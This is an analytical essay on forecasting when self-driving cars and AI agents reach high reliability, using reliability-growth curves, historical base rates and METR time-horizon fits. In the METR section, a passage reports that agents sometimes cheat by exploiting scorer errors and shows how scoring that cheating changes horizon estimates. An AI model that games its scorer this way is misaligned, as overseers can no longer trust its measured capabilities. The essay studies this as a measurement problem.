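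Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, the same improvement requires total exposure to grow by a factor of 526², or about 277,000. If the fleet had driven a million miles when it reached 1,000 miles between failures, it would need a total of about 277 billion miles to match the human rate.

This example works only if the 1,000 miles and the 526,000 miles measure the same thing. Tesla's tracker and California's old test reports count disengagements, whereas the human rate is based on crashes. If one disengagement in 50 would otherwise have become a crash, a car that drives 1,000 miles between disengagements would drive 50,000 miles between crashes without its driver's help. It would then need only 3.4 doublings to reach the human rate, which cuts the slower forecast from 15 years to less than six. Nobody knows the true ratio, and it may change as the software improves. Pan and colleagues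 advise against combining the two kinds of event without a model of their severity.

Waymo's record shows how misleading a combined curve could be. Its test cars averaged 12,100 miles between disengagements in 2018 and 2019. In the insurance institute's study, its driverless cars averaged about 780,000 miles between crashes, and most of the study's miles were driven several years later. Joining the two points suggests that the distance between failures doubled six times in about five years, or once every ten months. Some or all of that apparent progress could come from counting crashes instead of disengagements.

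### When the trend changes

A small number of failures can fit very different trends. Suppose a fleet has nine crashes one year and four the next over the same mileage. The best estimate is that the crash rate halves every ten months, but the 95% range runs from halving every four months to rising 44% a year. Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death through June 2026, far too few to estimate how fast the rate of such crashes is changing.

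Zhao and colleagues argue that growth models cannot show that a car meets a very low limit on serious failures, even if their past predictions were accurate. The latest software update may have made the car much more dangerous, and the model will not reflect this until a failure occurs. For example, if an update raised the rate of fatal crashes from one per 100 million miles to one per 10 million, a fleet driving four million miles a week would go two and a half weeks on average before the first fatal crash, and its projected failure rate would keep falling during that time.

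When a fleet expands into harder conditions, its overall failure rate can rise even as its cars improve everywhere. If cars fail once in 100,000 miles in their home cities and once in 10,000 on unfamiliar freeways, moving a fifth of their miles from home cities to those freeways multiplies the overall failure rate by 2.8. That cancels about 30 months of progress at Tesla's doubling time. Forecasters can avoid this by fitting a separate trend to each operating domain, but each trend is then based on fewer failures.

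A steady decline can also level off. Suppose a car has ten crashes per million miles, and in one of them another driver hits it in a way that no software could prevent. If engineers halve the other nine every year, the total goes from 10 to 5.5, 3.3, 2.1 and 1.6. The first year or two look much like a steady halving, but the total never falls below one. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but that is only weak evidence against such a limit, because a system with many failures left to fix would not yet be near it.

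Trends can speed up too. A new design for the driving software might cut failures by three-quarters at once, which is two doublings, or 40 months of progress at the old rate. Extrapolating from data before the change would then give too late a date, while including the jump in the trend could give too early a date, because it assumes that similar jumps will keep coming. The new design will also have undiscovered faults, so its early miles predict its future better than the old design's record does. It seems best to fit a new curve to data from after the change and estimate the chance of another such jump separately.

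### A model that puts robotaxis in 2081

Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, used a power law to forecast when driverless vehicles would be in broad commercial use. Perrone, who founded and runs an autonomous-vehicle company, projected 2067 for consumer cars, 2081 for robotaxis and 2253 for highway trucks. He projected that robotaxis would earn revenue with little or no remote help in 2051. He considered Waymo's paid service closer to a pilot because it relied on remote monitoring and served limited areas.

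For robotaxis, he assumed a failure rate of

0.0001 × *t*^(−0.4) × 2

after *t* test miles, where the 2 is the number of people killed in an average fatal crash. Reducing this to one death per 100 million miles takes 20,000^(1/0.4), or 57 billion miles. Perrone took off 10% because robotaxis face slightly less varied conditions than consumer cars, and assumed a billion test miles a year, including simulated ones. That gives 51 years of testing. A final failure-free test and five years for production and approval bring the total to 57.

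He did not fit the exponent of 0.4 to any driving data. He gives 0.3 to 0.5 as a plausible range, and small changes within that range greatly change the forecast.

| Growth exponent | Test miles before the 10% reduction | Years of testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 217 trillion | 195,000 |
| 0.4 | 57 billion | 51 |
| 0.5 | 400 million | 0.4 |

The number of deaths per fatal crash has a similar effect, because the formula raises it to the power of 2.5. Perrone assumed two deaths for robotaxis, five for trucks and one for consumer cars. Fatal crashes in the United States in 2015 killed about 1.09 people on average. Using that figure would cut the testing time from 51 years to 11 for robotaxis and from 224 years to five for trucks, although fatal truck crashes may kill more people than the average fatal crash.

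Perrone's target is also inconsistent. He defines broad commercial use as less than one failure in a billion hours, which at 30 miles per hour is one in 30 billion miles. But his calculation uses one in 100 million miles, which allows 300 times as many failures per mile.

With an exponent of 0.5, the date would depend on a separate assumption about computing power instead of on testing, and robotaxis would arrive in about 2051. Perrone started from a car that plans by searching the combined movements of 55 nearby objects ten times a second. He cut the computing this requires by about 99% to allow for shortcuts, and assumed that the power of computers in cars doubles every 2.5 years. Each extra object doubles the computing required, which makes the forecast date 2.5 years later. But Waymo's cars already carry passengers through busy cities with their current computers, which suggests that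 driving does not require a search on this scale.

Waymo's mileage also allows a rough check on the failure curve. Assuming one death per fatal crash, Perrone's numbers imply about 19 fatal failures in the first 271.3 million miles. Press reports identify two fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars over that distance, and none of the reports blames the Waymo. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Waymo avoids some difficult conditions, and Perrone would also count its simulated miles, which would lower the predicted rate. Still, the gap suggests that his starting failure rate is too high, his exponent is too low, or both.

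Perrone calls the paper a first attempt and recommends fitting its constants to data from real deployments. There may already be enough data to try this for disengagements or minor crashes. But his target concerns fatal crashes, and there are still too few of those to estimate an exponent.

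## Using the history of automation as a base rate

Forecasters who have too few failures to fit a curve can use base rates from past automation instead. For driving, the delay between an impressive demonstration and a later achievement can be 6 years or more than 31 years, depending on which demonstration and achievement the forecaster picks.

### Forty years of self-driving

| Date | Milestone |
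|---|---|
| 1987 | A German vehicle drives itself at 90 kilometres per hour on an autobahn near Munich |
| 1995 | A Carnegie Mellon minivan steers itself for about 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers work the pedals |
| 2004 | No vehicle finishes the first desert race run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, and the best covers about seven miles |
| 2005 | Five vehicles finish DARPA's second race, over 132 miles |
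| 2007 | Six vehicles finish a DARPA race through mock city streets with other traffic |
| 2009 | Google starts the project that becomes Waymo |
| 2014 | Karpathy takes his perfect ride around Palo Alto |
| 2020 | Waymo opens rides with nobody at the wheel to the public in Phoenix |
| February 2026 | Waymo reaches ten metropolitan areas |
| November 2026 | Waymo operates in 15 cities |

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976, was in the audience when Ernst Dickmanns announced the 1987 drive. In *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks (2019) called the drive monumental and blamed the long wait since then on rare situations, which average performance does not reflect. On the 1995 trip, for example, the car steered correctly for 98% of the distance, which is fewer than two nines (99%) per mile, though it must have looked like a nearly finished product to a passenger.

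Progress was also uneven. A forecaster who judged the field by the 2004 race would have been badly surprised 19 months later, when five vehicles finished a course of similar length. Google began work in secret in 2009, according to the Associated Press's *Waymo’s robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026), and opened a driverless service to the public 11 years later.

The later dates depend on what counts as a service. *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) dates Waymo's driverless rides in San Francisco to 2022, while EVMagz (2026) gives 2024, probably because riders had to join a waiting list at first. *Ready to Ride* (Waymo, 2026) announced the expansion to ten metropolitan areas, but only invited riders could use the service in the four new ones. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major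 US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 cities by September.

The next table shows the delay from three of these demonstrations to three possible end dates. The first is the opening of the Phoenix service. The second is October 2023, the last month of data in Waymo's first peer-reviewed study to find that its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The third is proof that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do, which nobody has yet.

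| Demonstration | Years to public service (2020) | Years to proof on injuries (2023) | Years to proof on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-country trip, 1995 | 25 | 28 | More than 31 |
| Desert race, 2005 | 15 | 18 | More than 21 |
| Perfect ride, 2014 | 6 | 9 | More than 12 |

All of these end dates refer to a limited operating domain, and Waymo's pause on freeways means that the wider task is unfinished by any definition. The delay is longer still if measured to wide use. *Autonomous vehicle timeline* (Stewart) estimated that about one American mile in 30,000 was driverless in 2024. Driverless mileage would approach all American driving around 2034 if it tripled every year, or around 2044 if it grew 75% a year. Those dates stretch the delay to between 20 and 49 years. Waymo's mileage grew faster than either rate in 2025, but its quarterly mileage then rose only slightly, from 49.9 million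 miles in the first quarter of 2026 to 50.7 million in the second.

The best starting point is probably the demonstration most like what the forecaster has just seen. For someone who has watched an AI agent complete one long job perfectly, that is Karpathy's 2014 ride in a self-driving car, and the delay is nine years if the target is proof of safety from injury data. But engineers had been working on the problem for almost 30 years by then, so the nine years cover only the final part of development.

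### How past forecasts did

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, has made the best-known forecasts of self-driving cars. *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015) reported his claim that a car able to drive itself on any road, in any condition, was two years away. In 2017 he said that owners could sleep in their cars in about two years. *Tesla Autonomy Day* (Dennin) reported that he expected the first robotaxis in 2020.

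Tesla began offering paid robotaxi rides in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat. By November 2026 the company was running cars without a supervisor in eight cities in Texas and Florida. Those cars had driven about 3.3 million miles, fewer than the 3.9 million injury-free miles needed to show that they injure people no more often than human drivers do. Owners of ordinary Teslas still have to watch the road.

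Musk's error was mainly about the technology, because Tesla could have deployed a reliable system almost at once by sending new software to cars its customers already owned. A company without a fleet would have had to build one first. Hudson Labs (2026) lists 151 predictions Musk has made about Tesla since 2019 and records whether each came true, when it did, and whether it was on time. Forecasters should keep records in this form, because knowing when a late prediction came true lets them measure the delay.

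Other executives did no better. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reviewed 20 forecasts from around 2017. By his count, none of the 18 that had come due had come true, even late. If these 18 were independent, the true success rate for such forecasts would be below about 15% at 95% confidence. But they were all about the same technology at the same time, so as evidence they are closer to one failure than to 18.

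Brooks published his own predictions on 1 January 2018. Most of them named a year before which something would not happen. He predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 10 major cities before 2025 or 50 of the 100 biggest before 2028. The first prediction was right, and the second almost certainly will be. He also predicted that no major city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He acknowledged that Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco by the end of 2024, eight years early.

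In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) does not count this as a miss, because people help the cars. He describes customer agents, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers leave open. The companies do not publish how often cars request help, though Brooks says people believe it is every few miles. During the San Francisco power outage in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, and so many requested confirmation that a backlog formed and stationary cars blocked junctions.

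This is a reasonable objection to calling the cars driverless. But Brooks relaxed the same requirement when he scored his 50-city prediction, which made that prediction harder to satisfy. If remote help is allowed in both cases, he was right about how widely the service would spread and much too pessimistic about how good it would be in one city. "No earlier than" forecasts also need careful scoring, because a forecaster can nearly always be right by naming a distant year. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that Tesla was not on a path to a real service, but that looks doubtful after Tesla's expansion this year.

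### Christiano's bets

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a probability, which makes his forecast easier to score. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride-sharing would be available to the public in 10 American cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen similar bets, some also requiring the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes. His probability was 60% in April 2016 and had fallen below 50% by 2018.

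He lost the bets because only Phoenix clearly qualified when they came due. Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas two years and seven months after the deadline, if invited riders count as the public.

Christiano concluded that he should have said 30% to 40%. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours studying the field, and had underestimated the gap between a system that is pretty good and one that is good enough. He also thought that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because by 2023 the technology was mature enough to deploy and the remaining delay depended on deployment conditions such as the pandemic's effect on ride-hailing.

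The result is weak evidence about who was the better forecaster. A sceptic who had given the ten cities a 10% chance would have put the probability of the actual outcome at 90%. Christiano put it at 40%, so the result favours the sceptic by a factor of 2.25. The dozen bets are not a dozen independent pieces of evidence, because one event settled nearly all of them.

Christiano's next forecast was much better. In 2023 he gave a median of about two and a half years, or early 2026, for service in 10 of the 50 largest cities. Waymo announced its tenth metropolitan area in February 2026, although one of the ten was Orlando, which is among the 50 largest metropolitan areas but not the 50 largest cities. Christiano had first written two years, then changed it within a minute of posting, and he cited the change as a sign of how unstable the estimate was.

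He also compared the bets with his forecast for transformative AI, meaning systems with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. He gave that about a 30% chance by July 2033, close to the chance he now thinks he should have given self-driving cars over seven years. But he had spent thousands of hours on transformative AI, and the AI researchers he most respected thought 30% was too low, whereas the experts he had consulted about cars thought 30% was too high. His experience with the self-driving bets made him somewhat more willing to trust sceptics, but he called this a small update.

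| Forecast | Outcome | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2015: full autonomy within two years | Owners still supervise in 2026 | Technology |
| Musk, 2019: robotaxis in 2020 | First paid rides in 2025, with an employee aboard | Technology |
| Christiano, 2016: 60% chance of ten cities by July 2023 | Ten metropolitan areas in February 2026 | Technology, then deployment |
| Brooks, 2018: no free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032 | Close to this in San Francisco by 2024, with remote help | Technology, though disputed for lack of proof that the cars need little help |
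| Brooks, 2018: not in 50 of the 100 biggest cities before 2028 | 15 cities in November 2026 | None so far |

### Automatic landing

British aviation regulators decided in advance that automatic landing systems on airliners must cause no more than one fatal accident in 10 million landings, or seven nines of reliability per landing. A British government research unit was landing aircraft automatically by about 1950. A Trident airliner made the first automatic touchdown on a passenger flight in 1965, and in 1972 regulators cleared the Trident to land automatically in thick fog, the condition that made the system worth having. These two steps came about 15 and 22 years after the research unit's landings.

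Proving seven nines by test flying would have taken 30 million landings without a failure, so the engineers relied heavily on redundancy instead. The Trident had three control channels, and if one disagreed with the other two, the system disconnected it. If each channel fails once in 10,000 landings and the failures are independent, two or more channels fail on the same landing about three times in 100 million landings (3 × 0.0001²).

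Majority voting among three systems would be hard to copy with AI agents, because three copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes and the vote would miss many of them. Landing is also a far more closed task than driving. The aircraft follows a radio beam to a runway that controllers keep clear, with a trained crew watching. Automating it still took two decades, and pilots still land most airline flights by hand. A forecaster who measured success by the share of landings flown automatically would call the system a failure, although it met its safety target long ago.

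### Reading medical images

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Both deadlines have now passed, and at the start of 2026 demand for radiologists and their pay were still rising.

People disagree about whether he misjudged the deployment of AI or the technology itself. Some optimists about AI think he was largely right about how well it would read scans but wrong about what that would mean for radiologists' jobs, since radiologists do more than read scans, and cheaper reading can lead doctors to order more of them. Sceptics reply that studies comparing the models with radiologists have had mixed results, and that the models do worse in hospitals than on clean test images.

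To compare the software's reliability with that of radiologists, a forecaster would need to know how many serious findings each misses among the same unselected patients. Employment figures don't show this. The answer also varies with the task and the conditions of use. In 2018, for example, American regulators authorised a program that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a doctor reading them. In a list of delays, the safest entry for radiology as a whole is more than ten years and not yet finished.

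### From three delays to a probability

In the three cases, the delay was 18 years for driving (2005 to 2023), 22 for automatic landing and more than 10 so far for radiology. The two finished delays are similar mainly because of the dates chosen, so they don't show that automation takes about 20 years. Leaving out radiology would also bias the estimate towards short delays, because slow cases are the most likely to be unfinished.

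A simple way to include all three is to assume that an unfinished project has the same chance of success every year, without claiming to know that chance. Before looking at any cases, the forecaster treats one in 10, one in 100 and one in 1,000 a year as equally plausible. If *k* cases have finished and all the cases together have lasted *S* years, the probability that a new case is still unfinished after *t* years is

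(*S* / (*S* + *t*))^*k*

With all three cases, *S* is 18 + 22 + 10 = 50 and *k* is 2. The chance of still being unfinished after ten years is (50/60)², or 69%, which leaves a 31% chance of success by then.

| Cases used | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2 years | 18 years | 162 years | 36% |
| Driving and landing | 2 years | 17 years | 86 years | 36% |
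| Driving, landing and unfinished radiology | 3 years | 21 years | 108 years | 31% |

Driving alone supports a range of 2 to 162 years, which is too wide to be a useful forecast. Adding two more cases narrows the range, but not enough to rule out either a quick success or a wait of a century. Counting the delay for driving from 2014 instead of 2005 raises the ten-year probability from 31% to 35%, and counting from 1995 lowers it to 27%. The choice of start year changed the measured delay by a factor of three, but it matters much less once the forecast accounts for how little evidence the cases provide.

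Assuming the same chance of reaching high reliability every year is unrealistic, since a system that fails on one task in ten is unlikely to become highly reliable next month. A forecaster who knows the current failure rate should move some probability from the first years to later ones. Choosing which past cases of automation to include is harder. People remember the long struggles and forget the tasks that machines took over quickly, which makes delays look too long. They may also overlook projects that never finish, which makes delays look too short.

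A forecast can also be right about a technology but wrong about which company will succeed with it. Someone who predicted driverless taxis in 2018 would have been right, but could easily have picked Cruise, Uber, Lyft, Apple, Argo, Voyage, Drive.ai or Ghost Locomotion, which all closed or sold their self-driving programmes.

### Whether driving is a good guide to other work

Brooks argued in 2019 that AGI cannot arrive before machines can drive, because a machine with general human-level intelligence could drive a car. Chris Urmson, who once led Google's project, had given a range of 30 to 50 years for driverless cars, and Brooks took this as a sign that AGI was at least that far off. One of his readers quoted other interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by 30 to 50 years of phasing in. Brooks replied that Urmson meant cars that can go anywhere.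 If the range partly reflects how long it takes to replace a country's cars, it is weak evidence of when a machine will be able to drive them.

Even if Brooks is right, his argument applies only to a machine that can do everything. An agent could still become very reliable at accounting before any car can drive itself across a snowy city. Driving may be harder for a machine than engineering, even though people find it easy, because it relies on perception and quick reactions that evolved over a very long time. METR's finding that AI systems were improving several times faster at software than at driving fits this view. Others add that AI can change a lot in a decade. At the end of 2011, neural networks were a neglected part of the field.

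The strongest similarity between driving and many other jobs is that they include rare situations in which a mistake has serious consequences. Christiano doubts that this will hold back the automation of most work as much as it held back self-driving cars. He argues that driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, whereas a software engineer has time to think and can run tests before anyone uses the code. His argument seems right for work that somebody can easily check and undo, but it is less convincing for an agent that sends payments or deletes records.

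Checking an agent's work and retrying rejected attempts can raise reliability, but the gain is limited by how well the check catches errors. Suppose an agent gets 90% of tasks right, and an automatic test accepts every right answer and rejects nine in ten wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 90% chance of producing an accepted right answer, a 1% chance of an accepted wrong one, and a 9% chance of a rejection and another try. However many times the agent tries, about 1.1% of accepted answers (1 in 91) will be wrong. Retrying has raised reliability from 90% to about 98.9%, and any further improvement has to come from a better test or a better agent. Some tasks don't allow retries at all, such as driving a car through a junction.

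Software also avoids some of the physical limits on self-driving cars. Patel suggested to Karpathy that a car's need to react quickly restricts the size of its model, which is much less of a constraint in office work. Karpathy thought this roughly right, though he expected some limits on speed in any service that runs at a large scale. Power is another constraint in cars. By one rough estimate, a driving computer ten times as powerful as Tesla's would use about 6% of the car's range. A sceptic replied that Tesla could put a $100,000 computer in a test car, and would have good reason to show off the result if model size were the main obstacle. The counterargument was that Tesla has little reason to train a model for hardware it cannot sell. Neither side has experimental results that would settle whether model size is the main obstacle.

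AI agents don't require building vehicles, but this may save less time than it seems. In 2018 Waymo arranged to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans, but in August 2025 it had only about 2,000 cars in service. The supply of cars evidently did not hold it back. Cost and the work of preparing each city may have, and an agent could need similar preparation for each new company. Radiology software doesn't require vehicles either, and it is still unfinished after ten years.

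Light regulation could help agents in some fields, but regulators often step in after a failure. China had planned for mass production of self-driving cars by the end of 2025, but after a crash killed three students that March, it approved only narrow trials by two of the nine carmakers that had applied. In Patel's interview, Karpathy said he expects knowledge work to face its own versions of the obstacles self-driving cars have met, including legal and insurance questions, reliance on hidden remote workers, and people who disable a Waymo by putting a traffic cone on it.

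The largest difference may be that AI can help build better AI, while a self-driving car cannot write its own software. People disagree about how much AI already contributes. In early 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by about the end of that year. A critic called this a failed prophecy, and a user of the company's coding tools replied that it was off by only a few months. Anthropic has since reported that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, which suggests that the forecast was not absurd, although it was late even at Anthropic.

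Faster coding shortens only part of the delay. Suppose reaching human-level reliability would take ten years, with six spent on engineering and four on waiting for rare failures to appear in use. If AI made the engineering ten times faster, the total would fall to 4.6 years, four of them still spent waiting. The wait could also be shorter for agents than for cars, because agents accumulate exposure faster.

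## Converting a 50% benchmark result into a 99% forecast

Few companies publish how often their AI agents fail at real work, so forecasts usually start from benchmarks. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, but its headline figure is for a 50% success rate. A company that wants an agent to pay invoices unsupervised needs a success rate of at least 99%. To convert a 50% horizon into a 99% horizon, a forecaster has to know how quickly the success rate rises as tasks get shorter. This is so uncertain that a 12-hour horizon at 50% could mean a 99% horizon of ten minutes or half a minute.

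### How METR fits a time horizon

METR starts by measuring how long people need for each task. It pays skilled contractors to attempt the task, typically about four times, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For example, successful attempts of 30 minutes and two hours have a geometric mean of one hour. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR used a time assigned by an expert for 29% of its tasks because it had no valid human time for them. In some cases, this was because too few people had succeeded.

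METR then has the agent attempt each task six times. An automatic scorer marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *s* × log₂(*h* / *t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon and *s* is the slope. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, so each halving of the task's length adds *s* to it. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fits this curve to METR's data, and the slopes for leading models average about 0.6. At that slope, halving the length multiplies the odds of success by about 1.8 (e^0.6). An agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete 50% of 12-hour tasks, 65% of six-hour tasks and 77% of three-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 2 hours 25 minutes.

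### The latest values and their limits

In February 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the same model's 80% horizon on METR's chart is four hours.

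The 16-hour limit comes from a shortage of long tasks. To estimate an agent's horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it completes. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Horizon estimates also depend on which tasks are in the suite. When METR expanded it from 170 tasks to 228, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

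Agents also sometimes cheat, for example by exploiting an error in the scorer. METR gave three readings for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, depending on how it scored the cheating. Suppose that in 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks, an agent succeeds honestly 40 times, cheats 20 times and fails 40 times. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 50% if METR drops those attempts and 40% if cheating counts as failure. With a slope of 0.6, the corresponding 50% horizons would be about 13, 8 and 5 hours.

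METR published an update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models still do worse at tasks that need judgement than at coding. One new task was to design an AI evaluation, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. Longer tasks should make the 50% horizon easier to estimate. They help much less with the 99% horizon, because today's agents come close to 99% success only on short tasks.

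### Three curves with the same 50% horizon

One way to estimate the 99% horizon is to treat a task as something an agent has to survive. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment of a task, given no failure so far. If it is constant, the chance of success is

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

If an agent's hazard rate is constant, meaning that its chance of failing per unit of time stays the same throughout a task, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete 50% of 12-hour tasks and 25% of 24-hour tasks. METR made the same assumption when it converted Tesla's distances between disengagements into a time horizon. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a note from February 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord explains that he proposed a constant hazard in 2025 because it was the simplest assumption that fitted METR's data reasonably well.

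He changed his mind after Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve to the same data. This curve has a shape parameter, *k*:

*p* = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, appears to fall as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and appears to rise if *k* is above 1. Hamilton found values significantly below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. A lower *k* means a higher success rate on tasks much longer than the 50% horizon and a lower success rate on much shorter tasks. The 99% horizon is therefore probably shorter than Ord's original model implied.

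METR's logistic curve is a third option, which statisticians call log-logistic because it is logistic in the logarithm of the task's length. The table compares all three, with a slope of 0.6 for the log-logistic curve and a shape of 0.6 for the Weibull. The lag is how long the 99% horizon would take to reach the current 50% horizon if both keep doubling at the same pace.

| Curve | 99% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon if the 50% horizon is 12 hours | Lag if horizons double every 4 months | Lag if they double every 196 days |
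|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1/69 | 10 minutes | 2.0 years | 3.3 years |
| Log-logistic | 1/202 | 3.6 minutes | 2.6 years | 4.1 years |
| Weibull | 1/1,160 | 37 seconds | 3.4 years | 5.5 years |

A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, and dividing it by the log-logistic curve's slope of 0.6 gives 7.7 halvings of the task's length, so the 99% horizon is about 202 times shorter than the 50% horizon. It therefore has to double 7.7 times to reach the current 50% horizon, which takes about 31 months at four months per doubling.

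Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart, while METR gives 196 days for the whole period since 2019. The choice between them shifts the lag by about as much as the choice of curve. If Claude Opus 4.6 really had a 12-hour horizon at 50% in February 2026, and horizons double every four months, agents would reach 12 hours at 99% between early 2028 and mid-2029. With a doubling time of 196 days, the range would be 2029 to 2031. These dates apply to tasks like METR's. Work inside a company may be harder, since OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed only 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in October.

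Many uses need more than 99% reliability. Going from 99% to 99.9% shortens the horizon tenfold under a constant hazard, about 14-fold on the log-logistic curve and 46-fold on the Weibull. If horizons double every four months, reaching 99.9% takes a further 13, 15 or 22 months, respectively. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the Weibull curve gives a 99.9% horizon of less than a second, which is too short to describe any useful task. A result like this means the forecaster has extended the curve well beyond the data.

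### Why Ord finds a larger gap

Ord reports that Hamilton's Weibull fit put the 99% horizon at one twentieth of the log-logistic value. In the table above, the ratio is about one sixth. Much of the difference probably comes from how the parameters were chosen. The table combines two typical values, whereas Hamilton fitted each curve separately to the same data. The fitted slopes and shapes also vary between models.

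Small changes in either parameter have a large effect. Zhao's slopes for five leading models in METR's older data average about 0.69, which puts the 99% horizon at about 1/100 of the 50% horizon. The gap between the curves grows to nearly 12-fold with a Weibull shape of 0.6, and to slightly more than 20-fold with a shape of 0.55.

Zhao reports that Hamilton's Weibull shape parameters for the best models range from 0.6 to 0.9. At 0.9, the Weibull 99% horizon is about 1/110 of the 50% horizon, almost the same as the log-logistic result with a slope of 0.69. The gap between the Weibull and log-logistic estimates could therefore be large for one AI model and negligible for another.

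The data do not settle which curve to use. Hamilton found that the log-logistic fitted slightly better. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but thinks the more important lesson may be that 99% horizons are very uncertain. This seems right, since the two curves nearly agree where METR has most of its information and differ mainly where it has little.

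### Whether the slope is changing

These lags all depend on the curve moving towards longer tasks without changing shape. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend because its 50% and 80% horizons have done so. But 80% success is far below 99%, and Zhao's fits suggest that the slope may have become shallower in recent models. The table applies his slopes to METR's newer data, with the 80% and 99% horizons calculated from the fitted curve.

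| Model | 50% horizon | Slope per doubling | Implied 80% horizon | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 0.60 | 20 minutes | 31 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 4 hours | 0.55 | 42 minutes | 44 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 54 minutes | 0.55 | 52 minutes | 57 seconds |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 hours | 0.46 | 2 hours 9 minutes | 63 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours | 0.42 | 1 hour 8 minutes | 20 seconds |

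From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew nearly sevenfold and the implied 80% horizon about threefold, while the implied 99% horizon fell by a third. If this pattern were real, agents would have become much better at long tasks without becoming any more reliable at very short ones. With Claude Opus 4.6's slope and a four-month doubling time, the lag would be 3.6 years instead of 2.6, and it would keep growing if the slope kept falling.

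There are good reasons to doubt the change in slope. Nguyen and Fithian fitted two versions of METR's model to part of the data and tested them on the rest. One version gives each AI system its own slope, and the other gives them all the same slope. The shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures, which suggests that some of the differences in slope between AI systems are noise. Zhao's method also differs from METR's. It puts GPT-5.2 at 17 hours, while METR's estimate is about six, as implied by Lee's description of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as twice that for GPT-5.2. A forecaster could reasonably treat a constant slope as the main case and a falling one as a serious alternative.

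The three curves above all assume that difficulty rises smoothly with the time a person needs. When Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship, they found that tasks that take a person 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

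This matters for the conversion because the log-logistic estimate of 3.6 minutes falls within the flat range. If an agent succeeds on 98.9% of tasks throughout that range, its 99% horizon is below 2 minutes. If an update raises its success rate to 99.1%, its 99% horizon jumps to more than 30 minutes, although users would barely notice a difference. Reporting the success rate itself would be more informative in that range.

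### Whether agents become less likely to fail as they work

Ord read Hamilton's result as evidence that an agent's hazard rate declines during a task. That would help on long tasks, because an agent that had worked for an hour without a fatal mistake would be less likely to make one in the next hour. Zhao shows that METR's curve cannot support this conclusion, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

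Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 2 per hour. The chance of success on a task is e^(−hazard × hours).

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 14% | 52% |
| 2 hours | 82% | 2% | 42% |

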